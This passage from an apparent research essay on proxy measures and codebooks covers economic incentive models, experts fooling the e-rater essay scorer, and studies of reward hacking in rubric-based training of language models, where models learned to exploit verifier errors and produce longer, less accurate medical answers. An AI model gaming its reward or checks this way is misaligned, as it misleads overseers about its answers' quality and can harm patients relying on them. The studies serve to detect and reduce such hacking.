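To include this possibility, add a term c × x × y to the cost of effort, and assume that writers already engage with other people's arguments to some extent for their own reasons. If c is positive, the two kinds of effort compete, and each additional unit of courtesy reduces engagement by c units. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward for perfectly measured courtesy is then

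b = 1 − c

At c = 0.5, the newspaper should pay half as much for courtesy as it would if the two didn't compete. If engagement were worth twice as much as courtesy, the formula would become 1 − 2c, and the best reward for courtesy at c = 0.5 would be zero, even though courtesy is valuable and the newspaper can measure it perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme result for a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor can freely shift effort between detail and punctuality, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus, however small, would lead the contractor to put all their effort into meeting the deadline. Few real contractors are that responsive, but the result helps explain why such bonuses are rarer in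 home remodeling than in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

### Does the model apply to training an AI?

A developer can train a language model by scoring its responses and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The same distortion occurs here. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a model can't distinguish the proxy from the task it approximates, so for the model the proxy is the objective. That may be too strong for a language model, which can often explain the difference between courtesy and respect. But a teacher who knows what lessons are for may resist teaching to the test, while the model is adjusted only according to the score, so training doesn't directly reinforce anything the score omits.

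As with coders, a developer can reduce noise, but not distortion, by paying for several judges and averaging their scores. Averaging four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, so if rs is 6, the broad rating's net value rises from 0.25 to 0.57, above the narrow measure's 0.50.

Risk aversion doesn't carry over to training, because nobody has to compensate a model for an unpredictable reward. If r is zero, the broad rating has a net value of 1 however noisy it is, so rs = 2 isn't a meaningful threshold for training. That net value is too optimistic, though, because noisy scores slow down learning and the developer needs more of them.

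The economics doesn't depend on risk aversion, though. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews several models of incentives that leave it out, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manipulation can have the same effect as noise. In the example, let z be effort that goes into fooling the reader. It raises the rating as much as real courtesy or engagement but is worth nothing, and it costs z² / (2h), where h is higher when fooling the reader is easier. The writer chooses z = h × b, which wastes h × b² / 2. The net value of the broad rating is then

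1 / (1 + h/2)

This is the earlier result with h in place of rs. The broad rating is worse than a perfect count of courteous phrases if h is above 2, which means that a trick takes less than half the effort of the same amount of real quality. This version is probably a better guide to training than the one with risk aversion. It is also less reassuring, because averaging won't help if the same trick fools every judge.

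### What happens to the qualities an objective omits?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so after a certain point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

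In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The table uses this example with invented starting values and the added assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

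| | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total value rises at first, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement, but then falls below where it started. The score rises throughout, so designers who watched only the score would never see a reason to stop.

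Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the score. The minimum may be tolerable, but their main theorem shows that if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the total value eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the person chose to reward.

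The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The objective must stay fixed, and the robot must keep optimizing until its score is as high as it can get. It must also be impossible or undesirable to move too far in any direction, for example because further gains in an attribute become less and less valuable relative to the resources they use. A developer who stops training early might get the improvement in the first half of the table without the later decline, but the theorem doesn't show when that decline begins.

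It is also unclear how far the assumption about shared resources applies to civility. In a comment limited to 100 words, each word of thanks leaves one fewer for the reply. But a writer can adopt a kinder tone without using more words, in which case courtesy doesn't have to reduce engagement.

The researchers also show two ways to avoid the loss in their model. The robot could leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, though the researchers admit it is hard to protect a large set of things nobody has listed. Or the person could keep replacing the objective with whatever currently matters most. That guarantees improvement up to a point, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react.

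### Experts try to fool an essay-scoring program

Essay scoring offers a direct test of what happens when people aim at a measure. Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s, distinguished the quality he wanted to measure, such as good diction, from a stand-in that a computer could count, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Later programs combined many such stand-ins and weighted them to match human scores. One is e-rater, which Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed and now uses for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools.

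In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to fool E-Rater before ETS adopted it for the GRE. The 27 who took part included linguistics professors, students and specialists in writing assessment. The researchers told them how the program worked, including which cue words it searched for. They asked each participant to write two essays on each of two topics, one that E-Rater would score higher than it deserved and one that E-Rater would score lower. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer was attempting, scored the essays on the usual six-point scale.

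*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes the results and those of an earlier study by the same team, in which about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote ordinary essays. The table shows how often two scores were the same or a point apart.

| | Ordinary essays | Essays meant to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
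| e-rater and human readers | 93% | 65% |

On ordinary essays, e-rater looked almost as good as a second reader. When writers tried to mislead it, its agreement with the readers fell by 28 percentage points, while the readers' agreement with each other fell by 7. The two readers' scores still correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37.

The writers were much better at getting e-rater to score an essay too high than too low. Of the 30 essays they expected it to overrate, it overrated 26, and 20 of those by at least a point. Of the 24 they expected it to underrate, it underrated only 10. This makes sense if the features e-rater counts are hard to leave out of a good essay but easy to add to a bad one.

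The most successful trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Rewording the first sentence of a repeated paragraph and shuffling the rest also worked. Other writers rambled or argued badly, but used relevant vocabulary and complicated sentences. NCTE, the American association of English teachers, notes in a bibliography that some of these essays got the top score from e-rater and very low scores from the readers.

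These were experts who knew how the program worked, so the study can't show how many ordinary test takers could do the same. But the experts wrote only a few essays each and couldn't adjust them after seeing the scores, whereas a model in training gets a score for each of a very large number of attempts.

ETS responded partly by closing the loopholes. Later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human readers, and other filters check for off-topic essays. ETS also reduced the reward for inflating an e-rater score. Under the procedure that Wendler and Bridgeman describe, ETS uses e-rater only to check a human reader's score. If the two scores differ, a second person reads the essay, and the final score comes entirely from the human readers.

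ETS adopted this procedure after finding that e-rater scored test takers from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that some of these test takers had memorized long, well-written passages at coaching schools. This is only one possible explanation, but if it is right, people were already writing for the score in a real examination.

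By 2020 the procedure had changed, and the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores when the two closely agreed, according to an ETS web page quoted in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020). Perelman, a longtime critic of automated scoring, and three students had built a program that generated pages of nonsense from up to three keywords. One essay included the phrase "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a practice website that used e-rater. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit.

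In 2018, ETS researchers reported a filter that recognizes essays from this generator, though the underlying scores remained fairly high even for essays it caught. Perelman objects that students couldn't use the generator during an examination anyway, but could learn to write at length and use rare words, which the filter probably wouldn't catch. This is a good objection to patching a narrow measure one trick at a time. But the experiment tested e-rater alone, and in the actual GRE a human reader would have seen the nonsense too. An ETS study that replaced 5% of an essay's words with longer and rarer ones found only a modest gain.

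### When is a narrow reward safe?

A narrow reward is safe when people can't produce the rewarded part without producing the rest. In the economic model, c describes how the two kinds of effort affect each other. If c is negative, more of one makes the other easier, so a reward for courtesy would also increase engagement. At c = −0.5, the best reward rises from 1 to 1.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise argue that if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, a school has more reason to reward test scores.

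A phrase like "I see your point" is a poor thing for the newspaper to reward, because anyone can type it without reading the other comment. It would be safer to reward writers who restate the other person's argument so accurately that the person accepts the summary. A writer has to understand the argument to do that, unless a language model writes the summary. But a writer can understand an argument and still dismiss the person who made it, so this reward protects engagement but not every part of respect.

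The newspaper has to ask whether someone could produce the rewarded sign without being respectful, and how much effort that would take. The comment about immigrants shows that leaving out insults takes almost none. Checking that respectful comments usually contain the sign isn't enough, because good essays also usually had the features that e-rater counted.

If the measured and unmeasured parts of a job can be separated, an employer can still reward the measured part and protect the rest in some other way. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a reward for one can't draw effort away from the other. A factory may be able to separate production from maintenance this way, but a newspaper can't divide up a comment, because the same person has to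 be courteous and engage with the argument.

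## What happens when a language model is trained against a rubric?

Suppose the newspaper wants a language model to reply to readers' comments and trains it on scores for its replies, a method called reinforcement learning. In mathematics or programming, software can often score a response by checking the final answer or running the code. It can't check in the same way whether a reply is respectful or medical advice is good, so developers often use a rubric instead.

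### From a rubric to a reward

For each prompt, a person or another language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight. Positive weights mark things the answer should do, and negative weights mark things it should avoid. A verifier then says yes or no to each criterion. Here is an invented rubric for replying to the comment about immigrants, with the verdicts on one reply:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points earned |
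|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the writer | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Gives the date of the next school board meeting | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Says that immigrant parents may speak there too | 4 | No | 0 |
| Insults the writer | −3 | No | 3 |

The reply's points are the weights, ignoring minus signs, of the positive criteria it meets and the negative criteria it avoids. Dividing these points by the sum of all the weights, again ignoring minus signs, gives a reward of 6/10, or 0.60.

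The model writes several replies, often 8 or 16, to the same comment. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.10, a reply with a reward of 0.60 gets +1, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. A reply with a reward of 0.40 gets −1, and similar replies become less likely.

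Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a rubric is easier to inspect than one overall score from a judge, and that reward models trained on people's preferences tend to learn superficial features such as length. They also found that a rubric helped judges of every size they tested pick the preferred of two medical answers, and that small judges improved most. Rubrics can help even when the answer is checkable because, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out, a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

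Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a single score from 1 to 10. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%.

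GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the 31% may partly reflect the model learning what that judge accepts. The multiple-choice gain doesn't have this problem. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, like an examiner making a global rating, instead of adding up separate verdicts.

The reward can be misleading because the verifier misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. The verifier misapplies the rubric if the rubric requires a reply to say that immigrant parents may speak, and it accepts a reply that says only that "the meeting is open". If a reply gives the wrong address for the meeting, the verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still award 0.60, because no criterion covers the address. This second problem is an example of what Messick called construct underrepresentation.

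### When the verifier is wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Three members of the team had helped propose rubrics as rewards. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric.

In each subject they trained the model once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but never supplied rewards. On answers from the untrained model, the strong verifier matched the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects, and the weak one on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

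Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had just started to accept all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Even the lower figures may look high for a verifier that is right 92% of the time, because most criteria aren't met and a few wrong acceptances therefore make up a larger share of all acceptances. In medicine, the strong verifier wrongly accepted 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 3.2%. If the untrained model met about 29% of the criteria, roughly 16% of the verifier's acceptances were wrong before training. The same calculation gives about 31% for the weak verifier, so its ordinary error rate accounts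 for far less than the 65% seen later. Training had moved the model toward the kinds of answer that this verifier misjudged.

The verifiers' most common mistakes were accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, reading in something the answer didn't say, and accepting a related point in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. When the researchers trained 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models against the weak verifier, the share of wrong new acceptances rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the 7-billion-parameter model.

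HealthBench scores also differed between the two verifiers. The untrained model scored 21.4%. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, though nothing in the verifier's own scores indicated that training should stop. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require repeatedly consulting the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less likely the model was to produce the same answers without it. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak verifiers, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. But the test can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it only measures progress toward answers that follow that rubric.

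### When the rubric is incomplete

The strong verifier made fewer mistakes, and the model trained with it did better on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare that model's medical answers with the original model's. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same three models judged without seeing the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

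The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

One possible reason is what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Another 8.6% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met in the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

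This imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list ten facts that a good answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Longer answers made more claims, including more false ones, but the number of presence criteria an answer met had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false. The model may therefore have become less accurate mainly by saying more, not by getting a larger share of its claims wrong.

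Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations. They didn't train another model on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the decline disappeared. They also trained each combination of subject and verifier only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

The reference judges are also models. When the researchers compared them with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, the individual judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections. Human graders agree with one another about as well on similar tasks. But this comparison tests whether the judges can apply a rubric, not whether their overall preferences without one are sound.

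### Do judges without a rubric have biases of their own?

The judges who didn't see the rubric still had general instructions to rate conciseness and the other qualities in the table, with special attention to factual correctness. They also had to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions are sensible for judging medical advice, but they made the judges more likely to mark down the kind of answer that training had produced.

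The factual correctness scale had a similar effect. An answer with one or two errors scored 5, and one with three or four scored 3. If a model makes errors at the same rate but its answers become almost three times as long, its rating will fall. The lower rating doesn't prove that the model knows less medicine, though a patient might reasonably mind the extra errors.

The preference for the original model was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. Judges without a rubric preferred the original on about 57% of the HealthBench prompts that had a clear winner, compared with 82% for the researchers' own medical prompts. The trained model's HealthBench answers were only 1.7 times as long as the original's, but the questions differed in other ways too, so length may not be the whole explanation.

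*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a better idea of how far such judges can be trusted. Its researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, in four subjects and asked two judges without a rubric to compare its answers with the untrained model's. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
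| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached almost opposite conclusions about the same answers, so at least one of them must have had a strong preference unrelated to quality, or a very different idea of quality. A developer who had consulted only one judge would have been confident that training had worked or that it had failed, depending on which one. In writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model, so by this test, rubric training doesn't always make answers worse.

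The medical result has better support. The researchers also scored the answers on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether an answer gets the important decision right for the person asking, for example by making an emergency referral clear. The model's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on HealthBench's ordinary, more detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. This happened in all three training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation than it is for Mahmoud and colleagues' single run.

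A language model still applied the physicians' criteria, but it also applied the other set, so a general bias against the trained model's answers can't explain why one score rose and the other fell. The scores diverged because the two sets of criteria measured different things. The trained model had learned to mention more of what a good answer might contain, but it more often failed to make the main advice clear.

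### The effect of adding up criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to how the reward combines the criteria. When a reward adds them up, an answer can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. Naming one more specific item, without any analysis, raised it by 7.3 points.

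They proposed putting related criteria into groups and giving credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has two equally weighted criteria. The model recommends urgent care when it should 20% of the time, and it mentions a warning sign 50% of the time. If the two are independent, the average rewards are:

| | Adding the criteria | Requiring both |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35 | 0.10 |
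| Warning sign rises from 50% to 90% | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Urgent care rises from 20% to 60% | 0.55 | 0.30 |

When the rubric adds the scores for the two criteria, both improvements earn the same reward, so the model gets nothing extra for making the harder one. When an answer must meet both criteria, improving the urgent-care advice earns 0.20, while mentioning the warning sign more often earns only 0.08.

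In medicine, grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the verifier score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of it, which again suggests that an overall judgment informed by criteria works better than a simple sum. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the decline.

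The full method also adds a condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing the score on the detailed criteria. The untrained model scored much higher on the physicians' criteria, at 54.1, but met fewer of the detailed ones.

This weakens the claim that missing penalties explain everything but doesn't refute it, because most of the loss remained after grouping. The original rubrics also had no criterion against recommending an unnecessary high-risk test, so responses lost no points for it, and regrouping the existing criteria wouldn't add one.

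### Attempts to reproduce or reduce the problem

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced verifier error to study it. They added a bonus to a judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could see when training began to increase the bonus instead of the quality of the answers.

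This happened in six of eight combinations of dataset and bias. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but in the worst biased case training lowered its score to 36.1.

The model also exploited some biases much sooner than others. Exploitation began within about 120 steps when the irrelevant feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones early in training, but took more than 450 steps to begin when the feature appeared mostly in bad answers. This pattern is tentative because there were only six cases, but it suggests that a flaw is easier to find when exploiting it doesn't conflict with answering well. Wang and colleagues also built a program that estimates from training records when exploitation began, but it doesn't correct the verifier. They treat the ordinary rubric score as the standard in their experiments, so the experiments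 can't show what the rubric omits.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a flawed verifier harder to exploit. At each training step, they ignored a random subset of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, so that no single criterion could earn the model a reward every time. The verifier and the wording of the rubric stayed the same. A stronger judge then scored the models on questions and rubrics from outside the training data.

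Dropping half the criteria at each training step raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from the stronger judge late in training, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping similar criteria together helped a little more. In medicine, dropping 60% gave a worse result than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the concept remained.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the ordinary model peaked at 67.5% and then lost 21.5 points, while the model with dropout peaked at 69.8% and lost 16.4. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better model than using dropout and continuing to the end. Nearly every setting was run only once, so the two-point gain in medicine could easily be chance. Because the stronger judge was also applying a rubric, we can't tell from its scores whether the answers improved in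 ways that no rubric mentioned.

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics without training a model. They wrote tasks that demand a definite conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient. Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Another model then tried to write a high-scoring answer, and a checker decided whether it went beyond the evidence.

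An unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. One rubric counted a lack of trials as proof that a treatment could not work. That rubric was wrong as well as incomplete, and a more careful verifier would have applied the mistake more consistently.

On 45 especially difficult tasks, rubrics that followed the researchers' notes on what the evidence supported never rewarded an unsupported answer. But the checker used the same notes, so the test's design partly guaranteed this result. Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithfulness to the evidence helped, but the best of the three models tested this way still wrote exploitable rubrics for 22% of the difficult tasks.

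The exact rates are hard to interpret because they depend on the checker. When Qin and colleagues changed the checker but kept one model's rubrics, the answers and their scores the same, the rate rose from 33% to 76% with one replacement and to 67% with another. It seems safe to conclude that generated rubrics have serious gaps, but the percentage that do is uncertain.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to repair those gaps, a method called RubricArmor. Before training, one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs up to seven times. Researchers revising a codebook usually reread only the items coders disagree on, whereas this method is designed to find bad answers that the current rules accept without dispute.

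Rubrics from this process picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one test collection, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement didn't come from much longer rubrics. Models trained with the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained with other rubrics.

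Some of those comparisons used judges who didn't see the training rubrics, and models usually improved even when trained with rubrics written in one attempt. On one test that adjusts for response length, a small model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with such rubrics and to 24.3% with RubricArmor. The comparisons mostly used everyday requests, so the decline in medical answers may not be typical of rubric training.

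Yang and colleagues say their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect. A direct test would have judges with and without the rubric compare the models before and after training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. RubricArmor also depends on a model to detect each defect, so it can't repair a gap that both the attacking model and the confirming model miss. If neither flags a polite reply that accepts the exclusion of immigrant parents, the revised rubric will still reward it.

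## How can one tell whether a codebook has lost the concept, and how can it be repaired?

Coders can't report that a codebook has lost part of a concept if they all miss that part, so a researcher who suspects such a loss needs evidence beyond the agreement figure. Six checks are practical for most projects. None is conclusive, and a codebook can pass most of them but fail the one that matters for its intended use.

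### Ask people who never saw the codebook

The most direct check is to have perhaps ten readers who don't know the codebook rate a random sample of coded comments, and then compare their average ratings with the codes. The readers rate each comment as a whole by answering one question, such as "How respectful is this comment toward the people it addresses or discusses?" The sample must include comments in which the coders found nothing, but it needn't be huge. If 5% of the comments coded "civil" are really uncivil, a random sample of 60 of them will include at least one uncivil comment about 95% of the time.

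To estimate how closely the codes should match readers' ratings, the researcher can split the readers into two groups and correlate the groups' average ratings. If the codes correlate with the readers' ratings much more weakly than that, they are missing something that the readers share. The researcher can also read the mismatches for a pattern. A dozen mismatches of the same kind, such as polite comments that all exclude someone, are more worrying than a dozen unrelated mistakes.

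Readers' idea of the concept can be narrower than the codebook's, though. Muddiman's participants objected more to bad manners than to violations of political norms, so readers like them might fault a codebook for counting politely worded exclusion.

Language models might be good enough as the fresh readers for a rough comparison of two codebooks, but not for finding the comments that a codebook gets wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their judgments followed a shared pattern that differed from the humans'. The models and the humans still ranked the three experimental settings in the same order.

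### Count what each rule removes

To check whether a codebook has lost the concept, the researcher keeps every version of it and sets aside a sample of comments before the revisions begin. Coders apply each version to that sample, and the researcher lists the comments whose labels changed. Fresh readers then judge whether the new labels are better. The researcher should worry if a rule mostly removes comments that the readers would have kept, especially if those comments have something in common.

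An experiment on rules for AI systems shows why comparing labels is better than comparing wordings. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) rewrote five rules, adapted from a list of principles for Anthropic's model Claude, so that different interpretations would lead to the same verdict. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when every interpreter gives the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly between two. One rule said that a response "must respect" everyone's privacy, independence, reputation and other rights. After the rewrite, it said that a response "must not infringe upon" them, and entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096.

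Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most found no substantial change of meaning in the versions the researchers selected. But a curt reply that ignores a person's wish for independence might satisfy the new rule and fail the old one. To see how often that happens, the researchers could count the responses whose verdicts changed and judge each one afresh.

The counts can be misleading when rules overlap. If two rules would each remove the same 20 comments, all 20 are counted under the rule that came first. If the researcher instead drops one rule at a time from the final codebook, neither seems to remove anything, because the other still excludes the same comments. A small count can also understate the loss if the few comments removed were the only examples of an important kind of incivility.

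### Compare groups that ought to differ

If the researcher already knows that one group of texts has more of the quality than another, the codes should show that difference. The checklist that scored experienced physicians below students failed this test. A civility researcher could ask 50 people to answer a neighbor they disagree with but respect, and another 50 to brush the neighbor off without breaking the site's rules. If the codes don't separate the two sets of replies, or rate the dismissive ones as more civil, the codebook is probably measuring something other than civility.

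How hard the test is depends largely on which groups are compared. Comments that moderators deleted will differ from the rest in how often they contain words from almost any list of insults, because moderators look for insults too. The comments in each group may also differ in length, topic or dialect, any of which could produce the expected result.

Researchers can also look for differences that shouldn't exist. Harvey and colleagues describe one such check, in which researchers train a model to predict something the annotations shouldn't reveal. In some widely used datasets for testing language understanding, such a model could identify which annotator had produced an example. If a model can similarly identify a writer's dialect from civility codes, the coders may be responding to the dialect.

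A codebook can also pass a validity check because its labels predict something coarser than the intended construct. Harvey and colleagues cite a project in which annotators labeled people's emotions at specific moments in videos. Practitioners judged the labels by whether they could predict broader outcomes, such as whether a person was generally sad. Labels can predict such outcomes even if they are wrong about most individual moments.

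### Try to reproduce the codes without reading

A researcher can use a short program to test whether the coders needed to understand the comments. The researcher uses half of the coded comments to build a simple rule based on words, punctuation and length, then has the program apply it to the other half. If the program's codes match a coder's about as well as a second coder's do, the codebook may have reduced the concept to those features.

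If a program can predict the codes from features of the text, that is a problem only when those features aren't the concept itself. A word list should reproduce codes for vulgarity, for example. The researcher should therefore also compare the program's labels with the fresh readers' ratings. If the labels match the codes well but the ratings badly, the codebook may have lost the concept.

If a program fails to predict the coders' decisions from surface cues, the codebook may still have lost the concept, because the coders may rely on a cue that nobody thought to include. Length is also hard to interpret as a cue, since answering someone's argument takes more words than dismissing it.

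High agreement between judges doesn't rule out keyword matching. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.867 for four model judges on 250 responses. The researchers examined the low-agreement cases and traced most of the discrepancies to superficial keyword matching or too much leniency. If all four judges had matched the same keyword, they would have agreed, and a review of disagreements would have missed the case.

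### Push for high scores and look again

A codebook that will guide a reward or a ranking needs a harder test. The simplest is to mix the highest-scoring comments with others and ask fresh readers to judge them all. A more demanding test is to give writers the codebook, ask them to revise a comment for a higher score, and then have readers compare the two versions without knowing which is which. A developer can go further and train a model on the scores, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. In each case, the researcher should worry if the scores rise but the readers' judgments don't improve.

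Readers will normally rate high-scoring comments as less extreme than the codes do. Suppose the codes correlate 0.6 with readers' ratings, and the researcher selects comments that score two standard deviations above average. If the relationship is linear, readers will rate those comments only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. A result well below 1.2 would suggest that the codes track respect less well at the top of the scale, which is the part that a ranking uses.

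Selecting from existing comments can make a codebook look safer than it is, because nobody wrote those comments to score well. But skilled writers who try to beat the rules may find tricks that ordinary commenters never would. The fresh readers can also be fooled, for instance by length or a confident tone.

### Separate the text, the coder and chance

The last check splits disagreement into its causes. It needs many coders for the same texts, and some of them must label part of the sample again a few weeks later. Let r_other be the correlation between two coders' labels, and r_same the correlation between one coder's labels on the two occasions. Then, as shares of the variation in the labels,

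slips = 1 − r_same

lasting differences between coders = r_same − r_other

If r_other is 0.56 and r_same is 0.84, slips account for 0.16 and lasting differences for 0.28. Some of the 0.28 arises because some coders are stricter than others on every text, which the researcher can detect by comparing how often each coder uses the label. The rest comes from disagreement about particular texts. To see how much of that disagreement may be valid, the researcher can divide the coders into two panels and check whether the same texts split both. Baden and colleagues suggest subtracting valid disagreement from total disagreement before calculating reliability.

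The same subtraction helps with model judges. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), models judged which of two responses a written principle favored. Different models disagreed in 27.8% of cases, but repeated runs of one model disagreed in 19.5%, so that much disagreement would be expected anyway. Only the other 8 points or so, about 30% of the disagreement between models, came from differences in how they interpreted the principles.

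A vague rule can split every panel too, so someone still has to read the disputed texts. When coders relabel texts, they may remember their first answers, or change them because they now understand the concept better. Harvey and colleagues found no accepted standard for how long to wait before relabeling.

The most serious limitation of this check is that a narrow codebook does well on it, because coders have little left to disagree about. The researcher should therefore also give the open question to a separate group of people. If those people split evenly on a comment but every coder gives it the same label, the label comes from a rule in the codebook, which the researcher should be able to defend.

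### An audit of two codebooks

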